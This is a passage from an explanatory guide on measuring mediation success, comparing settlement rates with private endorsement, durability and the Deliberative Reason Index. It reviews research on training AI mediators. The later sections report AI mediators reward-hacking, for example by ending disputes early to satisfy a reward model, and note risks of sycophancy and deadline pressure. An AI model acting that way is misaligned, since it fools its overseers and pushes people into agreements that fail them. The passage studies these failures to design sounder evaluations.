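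The mediator's style also seems to matter. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared styles of mediation using data from the same period. Manipulation, in which mediators use their power to change what the parties stand to gain or lose, did most to produce formal agreements, while facilitation did most to reduce tension permanently. A re-analysis by Constantin Ruhe and Iris Volg found that lighter forms of mediation contributed less to stable peace than Beardsley had estimated. *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, a reply to them, accepts that finding but argues that almost all of Beardsley's original implications still hold.

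An agreement reached under pressure can last if the pressure continues. Egypt and Israel have been at peace since 1979, and the United States has given both countries large amounts of aid over that time, though nobody can say how long the peace would have lasted without the aid.

Deadline pressure can produce apparent agreement even in small disputes. A tenant may accept a repayment plan in a courthouse corridor because the eviction hearing starts in an hour, and find two months later that they could never afford it. An AI mediator creates the same kind of pressure, which ends as soon as the party signs, when it sends daily reminders that an offer is about to expire.

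### Checks before declaring agreement

Before telling a group that it has agreed, a facilitator should privately ask each person what they will do first, by what date, and what might make them stop. Asking "Do you accept this?" is less useful because someone who has misunderstood the terms will say yes. In the jersey dispute, the seller might write, "I'll send the refund when the jersey arrives," while the buyer writes, "I'll post the jersey when I get the refund." Larger groups can use a confidential ballot, as deliberative polls do. If a single no would be easy to trace, the facilitator can say only that the draft needs more work.

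Next, the facilitator can test the text on concrete cases. Suppose the buyer and seller have both agreed to "take down their reviews." The facilitator could ask each of them separately whether the buyer may delete the words but leave the one-star rating, and what happens if the buyer's sister posts a complaint. The facilitator should also remove whatever is pushing the parties to settle in one case, by asking, "Would you still keep to this plan if the hearing had already been canceled?" Four or five cases are probably enough, since people get tired of hypotheticals.

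An AI can write the cases, but it shouldn't replace them with its own opinion of whether the text is clear. Dong and colleagues built a set of policies, some of which sounded decisive but led to disagreement, while others sounded loose but didn't. Language models asked to rate how ambiguous each policy was ranked them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. The researchers designed the set to expose this weakness, so models should make fewer mistakes on ordinary texts, but asking people about cases avoids the problem.

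Parties should know beforehand who will see their answers. Liu and colleagues recommend getting everyone's consent and showing the questions and combined results to all participants. They warn against letting an employer use the method to monitor staff, and say people should treat a difference in answers as a reason to talk. A mediator may need to keep some answers private, but should say so before asking.

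If some members still disagree, the facilitator can record their dissent, as appeal courts publish dissenting opinions alongside a ruling. The dissenters should write or approve the wording, and the record should include how many people dissented. Recording dissent lets people go along with a decision without pretending to support it, and lets later readers see which objections the group knew about. Dissenters who fear retaliation should be able to leave their names off the record, or refuse to have their dissent published if the group is so small that everyone would guess who they were.

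None of this works if people think disagreement is a failure. The facilitator should say at the start that the group can finish with a full agreement, a partial one or none, and describe all three in the same tone. An AI could offer them as equally prominent buttons.

These checks will sometimes break a deal that would have survived without them. Negotiators who left a clause vague on purpose won't want a facilitator to test it. They can keep it vague, but they should then write into the agreement that the point is open, who will settle it and by when, and what each side will do until then.

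## Measuring success without rewarding superficial agreement

A facilitator who tests a deal before announcing it will announce fewer deals than one who doesn't. If a court ranks its mediators by how many cases they settle, or a developer trains an AI to maximize that number, the careful facilitator will look worse.

### Two facilitators with 100 groups each

Suppose two facilitators each work with 100 groups and get these results:

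| | Facilitator A | Facilitator B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that publicly agreed | 80 | 60 |
| Groups in which every member privately endorsed the agreement | 50 | 54 |
| Groups that still kept the agreement after six months | 40 | 50 |

A has a higher settlement rate than B, 80% to 60%. But in 30 of A's agreements at least one member privately didn't endorse the terms, compared with 6 of B's. After six months, half of A's agreements had collapsed and only a sixth of B's had, so B does better on durable agreement.

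Durability rates depend on which groups are counted. Of the agreements reached, 83% of B's and 50% of A's lasted. But a third facilitator who settled the ten easiest cases and gave up on the other 90 could score 100%. Dividing lasting agreements by all the groups that started gives 50% for B, 40% for A and 10% for the third. A hopeless case then counts as zero whether the facilitator ends it early or forces a deal that collapses. Evaluators should still count collapsed deals separately, because one side may already have paid or moved out.

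The example also shows why people like settlement rates. With 100 groups per facilitator, a gap of 80 to 60 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of 50 to 40 easily could be (p = .15). A study would need nearly 400 groups per facilitator for an 80% chance of detecting the smaller gap, and the researchers would have to wait six months for the results.

### What happens when a measure becomes a target

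A measure often stops being reliable once people aim for it, which economists call Goodhart's law. A mediator's settlement rate is informative until the mediator tries to raise it, because they can do so by pressuring whichever party gives in more easily. This may have happened in some of the Albuquerque cases.

Approval of a group statement has a similar weakness, because the easiest way to raise approval is to remove whatever divides people. In the Israeli-Palestinian dialogue, a strict approval threshold would have removed the demand to end the occupation.

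A narrower spread of opinion can mean that people persuaded one another or that somebody gave up. Suppose four neighbors rate a parking plan 2, 3, 3 and 9 out of 10. If the fourth gets tired of arguing and writes 3, the standard deviation falls from about 2.8 to 0.4. It would fall by the same amount if a good argument had persuaded the fourth neighbor to write 3. A facilitator judged by this measure would also have a reason to avoid discussions that help people see why they disagree.

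Satisfaction is worth asking about, but people may report it even when they are unhappy with the deal, as the shop owner in Albuquerque did. Training an AI on reported satisfaction would also encourage sycophancy.

### Measures that are harder to fake

**Private endorsement** is the share of groups in which every member, answering alone, accepts the agreement. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter version in a bargaining game. Three people decided who would share a pot of up to $10 and how to divide it, then each privately recorded the split. If the records of those sharing the pot didn't match, nobody got paid.

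With the researchers' new AI facilitator, 138 of 154 groups agreed in the chat on who would share the pot, but in 32 of those groups, the amounts people claimed didn't add up to the pot. The success rate is therefore 90% if you count all agreements in the chat and 69% if you count only those where the claims matched the pot.

Measuring compliance requires contacting the parties months later and asking each one separately whether both sides did what they promised. Returns to court are easier to check because researchers can search court records for requests to enforce the outcome, but someone who gives up on a $200 debt won't appear in those records.

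To measure whether people can **state the other side's view**, a facilitator could ask the seller in a refund dispute to list their main reasons for refusing. The buyer, working alone, would then write down what they think those reasons are, and the seller would mark which ones are right. A buyer who names two of four reasons scores 50%. Comparing scores from before and after the session shows how much the buyer learned. A facilitator could raise the second score by drilling the parties on each other's reasons, but that would do little harm.

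**Share of speech** is easy to calculate in a text chat by dividing each person's words by the group's total. It can look equal when power isn't, as it did for the Korean juniors. **Influence** needs a private record of what each person wanted beforehand. For decisions about amounts, a facilitator can adapt the weight used to study minority views in the Habermas Machine:

w = (group's decision − majority's average) / (minority's average − majority's average)

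Suppose three colleagues want to spend $20, $22 and $24 per person on a party, and a fourth wants to spend $40. They settle on $24. That is $2 above the majority's average of $22, and the fourth colleague wanted $18 above it, so the fourth colleague's weight, w, is 2/18, or about 0.11. If all four had equal influence, w would be 0.25. In a single group, the fourth colleague may just have had a weak argument. That explanation is less likely if junior staff get a low weight across many groups and topics.

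Detecting **steering** requires a comparison with unfacilitated discussions, as in the charity experiments. If randomly assigned groups with a facilitator give a charity 15% of their budget and groups without one give it 20%, the estimated effect is −5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues had no unfacilitated groups. Their participants moved 0.15 points on a five-point scale toward the policies they discussed, but this shift could have come from the facilitator or from the discussion itself.

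### Two indices of deliberation

Political scientists developed the Discourse Quality Index to score parliamentary debates. Coders rate whether speakers justify their positions, show respect, make constructive proposals and engage with opposing arguments. The experiment on AI-guided reflection used an index of this kind. A polite, well-argued discussion can score highly even if nobody understood what the others said.

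The Deliberative Reason Index, or DRI, instead measures whether people who agree on reasons also agree on options. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, explains how it works. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a smaller set of policy options. They do this before and after the discussion. The index compares every pair of participants:

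DRI = 1 − (2 / n_p) × Σ |ρ(C_i, C_j) − ρ(P_i, P_j)|

The DRI is 1 minus twice the average gap between how much two people agree on the considerations and how much they agree on the options. C_i and C_j are the ratings that persons i and j gave the considerations, and P_i and P_j are their rankings of the options. ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two people put everything in the same order and −1 if their orders are opposite. Σ adds up the gaps for all pairs of people, and n_p is the number of pairs.

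Suppose three roommates, Ana, Ben and Carla, rank five possible rules about noise. Carla then gets tired of arguing, and Ana and Ben settle their small differences. All three now submit the same ranking, although none of them has changed their view of the reasons.

| Pair | Agreement on reasons | Agreement on options, before | Agreement on options, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 |
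| Ana and Carla | −0.4 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Ben and Carla | −0.2 | −0.4 | 1 |

Before, the gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.13, so the DRI is about 0.73. Afterward the gaps are 0.2, 1.4 and 1.2, which average 0.93, and the DRI is about −0.87. The settlement rate would count this as a success, while the DRI falls sharply. (Flechtner gives the lowest possible score as −1, but the formula can go lower because two correlations can differ by as much as 2.)

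Researchers usually draw the index as a scatter plot, as *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes. Each point represents a pair of people, with their agreement on reasons on the horizontal axis and their agreement on options on the vertical axis. The closer the points are to the diagonal, the higher the score. After Carla gives in, the points for both of her pairs are far above the diagonal. A facilitator who sees points there should ask what made people accept an option that their reasons don't support.

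The two indices can give very different results. Flechtner reviews 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents scored about as well as people do on measures like the Discourse Quality Index. But their DRI rose only slightly, mostly on practical questions rather than ethically contested ones. No people took part, so these results are more of a warning about AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf than about AI facilitators.

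The DRI also can't detect steering, since a facilitator who talks everyone into the same reasons and the same option produces a perfect score of 1. A good deal can score low if people support it for different reasons, as with the endangered-species law in Sunstein's argument. A low score may be worth investigating in a citizens' assembly, but two parties settling a refund can reasonably ignore it.

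### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

People can agree on which considerations matter, and how these lead to one option or another, while still wanting different things. Political scientists call this meta-consensus, and the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) is one way to measure it. Two roommates might agree that their dispute is about one person's sleep and the other's music exam, but still disagree about which should come first. That agreement is progress, but a settlement rate would not measure it.

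In a small dispute, 30 survey questions would be too many. A facilitator could instead ask each party to list privately what they need to settle, then divide the number of issues on both lists by the number on at least one. If the buyer lists the refund, the wrong jersey and an apology, and the seller lists the refund and the bad review, they share one issue out of four, or 25%. If both later list the refund, the two reviews and the apology, the overlap is 100%, even if they haven't agreed on any of them. A mediator could also raise the overlap by dropping an awkward issue, so it helps to check whether anything important has disappeared from the lists.

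### Mediated and tried cases in Maryland

Long-term evidence on ordinary mediation is scarce. In *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter compared small-claims cases in Maryland that used alternative dispute resolution (ADR) with cases that went through the normal court process. About 88% of the ADR sessions were mediations and the rest were settlement conferences. The ADR cases are related to those that observers coded in the study of mediators' techniques, but this study adds a comparison group.

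Courts offered alternative dispute resolution only when a volunteer was available. The researchers took the comparison cases from days without a volunteer, using the court's own referral criteria. This is much better than comparing people who accepted mediation with people who refused it. But assignment wasn't random, so the researchers had to adjust for differences such as income, age and type of case.

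On the day, people who had used alternative dispute resolution (ADR) were more likely to say they had been able to express themselves and had taken responsibility for the dispute. After adjustment, the predicted chance of saying the issues were fully resolved was 65% with ADR and 45% without. The full report, the Administrative Office of the Courts' *Impact of Alternative Dispute Resolution on Responsibility, Empowerment, Resolution, and Satisfaction* (2016), also found no significant difference in whether people thought the outcome was fair or felt that the other side had listened. The sample was too small to rule out an effect on either.

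Several months later, people who had used alternative dispute resolution (ADR) reported a better relationship with the other side than before and were more likely to say the outcome was working. Reaching an agreement in ADR predicted reports that the outcome was working, but not reports of a better relationship. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the conversation itself, and a court that counted only settlements would miss that benefit.

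In the best-known result, cases that reached an agreement in ADR had a 21% predicted chance of returning to court for an enforcement action within a year, compared with 42% for all other cases, including ADR cases that failed to settle. Cooperative people are more likely both to settle and to pay, so mediation may have caused only part of the gap. Enforcement actions also include steps such as taking money from someone's wages, which is a normal way to collect after winning a trial.

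To measure the effect of offering mediation, the researchers would need to compare all the cases assigned to it with all the cases that weren't, whether or not they settled. When they compared only the cases without an agreement, the results were inconclusive.

The follow-up survey lost participants, as any long-term measure will. Researchers made up to five calls per person and paid $10 for an interview, but reached only 166 of 402 people. ADR participants made up 51% of the original sample and 61% of those reached, so the two groups may have dropped out for different reasons. Charkoudian, who designed the study and did the statistics, also headed a mediation organization, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

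Older research points in the same direction, but its results vary a lot. Charkoudian and colleagues cite compliance rates for mediated agreements of between 59% and 93%. In one small-claims study, defendants who had tried mediation paid much more often than those who had gone straight to trial, even if they hadn't settled. Another study found only a marginal difference in compliance. Beardsley found that international mediation can look good for several years and then do worse, so the length of the follow-up can change the conclusion.

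### How researchers score and train AI mediators

Tests of AI mediators rarely continue after the conversation ends, and many involve no real parties to a dispute. Each of the four systems below could give a high score to superficial agreement.

In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) collected 737 hostile Reddit threads and asked 12 language models to write mediating messages. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 proposed principles for handling each thread, which people then corrected. A language-model judge read only the mediator's message and scored it from 1 to 10 against these principles. The 12 models averaged between 7.8 and 8.4, but they included GPT-5 and two versions of Claude 4.5, so some were scored against principles they had helped write.

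The judge didn't see how anyone reacted, so a mediator could score well by writing something warm and balanced that would infuriate both users. In a second test, a model played the users and replied to the mediation. The replies had fewer hostile words and exclamation marks, but were almost as argumentative as before. A mediator could reduce hostile words and exclamation marks by getting people to stop shouting, even if some stopped because they had given up. To test a mediator properly, researchers would at least have to ask the real users whether it had understood them.

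*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentMediation, a simulation in which language models play the mediator and the parties in 330 real Chinese disputes. A mediation counts as successful if every party accepts the final solution. The parties also rate their satisfaction, and a judge rates how far the parties converged and how likely they are to end up in court. The researchers convert these ratings to scores from 0 to 100.

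They then varied how the parties behaved. Accommodating parties put the other side's interests first, while collaborating parties looked for a solution that suited everyone.

| All parties are | Success rate | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given no particular style | 82% | 54.8 | 71.0 | 24.0 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 61.1 | 76.3 | 19.0 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.4 | 75.5 | 16.8 |
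| Competing | 11% | 35.0 | 33.0 | 64.0 |

Accommodating parties almost always settled and had the lowest litigation risk, but they were slightly less satisfied than parties with no particular style. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus. A mediator trained on success, consensus and litigation risk would score well by persuading people to put their own needs aside. Only the satisfaction score shows any sign of this problem, and it is the least reliable score. The judge's agreement with legal experts on satisfaction had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the experts agreed no better with one another.

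**A score for how far parties move.** Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProMediConv*, wanted a measure that captures more than the final result. They place each party in one of four states: denying responsibility, partly admitting it, negotiating details, or accepting the resolution. Their Mean Attribute Difference, or MAD, is the average movement:

MAD = (1 / N) × Σ [(sum of final state − initial state for each party) / number of parties]

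N is the number of cases, and Σ adds up their results. In a single case where one party moves from state 1 to 4 and the other from 2 to 4, MAD is (3 + 2) / 2, or 2.5.

The researchers trained their own mediator with a different reward. A language model read the conversation and judged whether the situation had worsened, stayed the same, improved or been explicitly resolved. Training on this reward raised the success rate from 77% to 91%, while MAD barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.99. The mediator reached more resolutions without moving the parties much further on average, as you'd expect if it was partly learning to satisfy the reward model.

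Wei and colleagues also found mediators that ended a dispute early by exploiting the reward. In their example, a woman was hurt when a neighbor's cats attacked her dog, and two mediations of the dispute got the maximum reward. In one, the parties merely "agreed to compromise", and MAD was 1.5. In the other, which the researchers consider more thorough, the cats' owner agreed to pay part of the medical costs, and MAD was 3.0. But neither deal, as printed, specifies how much the owner will pay, so even the better-scoring one could fail when the bill arrives.

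MAD matched the judgments of experienced mediators fairly well (correlation of 0.74), but its top state is acceptance, so a mediator can raise the score by getting people to say yes. The lowest state is denying responsibility, even for someone who isn't responsible. If a tenant correctly says they owe nothing and then agrees to pay, that change would count as progress.

Liu and colleagues developed GUIDE, a system that learns from real conversations. They first recorded 432 discussions among groups of three, with AI facilitators following instructions the researchers had written. A language model then turned the transcripts, participants' ratings and results into a list of rules. A judge compared what the facilitator would say under each new version of the rules with what it would say under the previous one.

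The first version of the judge agreed poorly with people (a kappa of 0.29). Because of its errors, the facilitator learned to speak after a fixed number of messages, a rule that none of the people had recommended. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions and raised its kappa to 0.70.

Under one of the final 53 rules, the facilitator should not look for hidden disagreement when a group agrees quickly, enthusiastically and without pressure. Under others, it should challenge early agreement that has no reasons behind it. But people who are being polite can look enthusiastic in a transcript, and GUIDE learned from ratings given right after each discussion. A group that agreed quickly and left happy would look like a success even if its members had understood the agreement differently.

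The researchers compared 154 new groups using GUIDE with the earlier groups. Participants reported less friction (1.42 on a five-point scale, down from 1.60), and the facilitator spoke about 25% less often. In the bargaining game, the share of agreements that added up fell from 85% to 77%. That drop could be due to chance (p = .11), but it is a reason to check the deals as well as the ratings. Recording private answers is a strength of GUIDE, since most of these systems have nothing to check a public agreement against.

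### A minimal scorecard

A court or developer could start with five measures. The times are rough estimates.

| Measure | How to compute it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private endorsement | Groups in which everyone privately accepts the deal and describes the same next steps, divided by all groups | About two minutes per person |
| Durable agreement | Groups in which all sides say after six months that they have kept the deal and still accept it, divided by all groups | Several calls per person, a small payment and a six-month wait |
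| Understanding | Share of the other side's reasons that a party can name, after minus before | About ten minutes per person |
| Influence | Weight of outnumbered or junior members, compared with their share of the group | One private question before the session, plus some analysis |
| Steering | Average choice with the facilitator minus average choice without | Extra groups, and hundreds of them to detect a small effect |

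Organizers can report the settlement rate alongside these measures as a description of what happened, but nobody should be paid or trained to raise it. They can skip the first two rows for discussions that don't need a settlement. Where participants talk about violence or loss, organizers should also ask them about distress months later, given what happened in Sierra Leone.

Durable agreement is the most valuable of the five and the hardest to measure. Researchers in Maryland reached 41% of people. At that rate, they would hear from both sides in only about 17% of two-party disputes, assuming each party's chance of answering is independent. An AI could send reminders at almost no cost, though people may ignore them.

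Researchers should also report how much the missing answers could change the result. Suppose they reach 40 of the 60 groups that agreed under facilitator B, and 34 of those 40 have kept the deal. Then between 34 and 54 of the original 100 groups have kept it, depending on the 20 they couldn't reach.

### The risk of selective reporting

The main objection to a scorecard is that the more measures you collect, the easier it is to find one that makes you look good. With ten independent measures and no real effect on any of them, the chance that at least one reaches p < .05 is about 40%.

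The GUIDE study shows how this can happen. Liu and colleagues name psychological safety as their primary measure. Its average rose from 4.62 to 4.67 out of 5, which could be due to chance (p = .057). Their abstract highlights speaking comfort and reduced friction, two of many secondary measures. Participants' raw ratings of the facilitator were lower than in the first study and appear in an appendix. The main table adjusts these ratings for participants' lower expectations of AI. The adjustment is reasonable, and the paper reports all of these results, but someone who reads only the abstract would get a more favorable impression.

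Developers would do better to choose one primary measure before the test, and publish the other four whatever the results, than to combine all five into one score. With a combined score, whoever chose the weights could favor their own system, and a high settlement rate could hide a serious loss of influence for junior members. For disputes, the primary measure should be the share of all groups that reach durable agreement. For discussions without a settlement, it could be how well people can state the other side's view.

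Developers who train on any of these measures should keep at least one out of the reward. For example, they could train an AI mediator on private endorsement and use the six-month follow-up only to test it. If endorsement rises with each new version while durable agreement stays flat, the mediator has probably learned to get people to say yes on the form without improving the agreements themselves.
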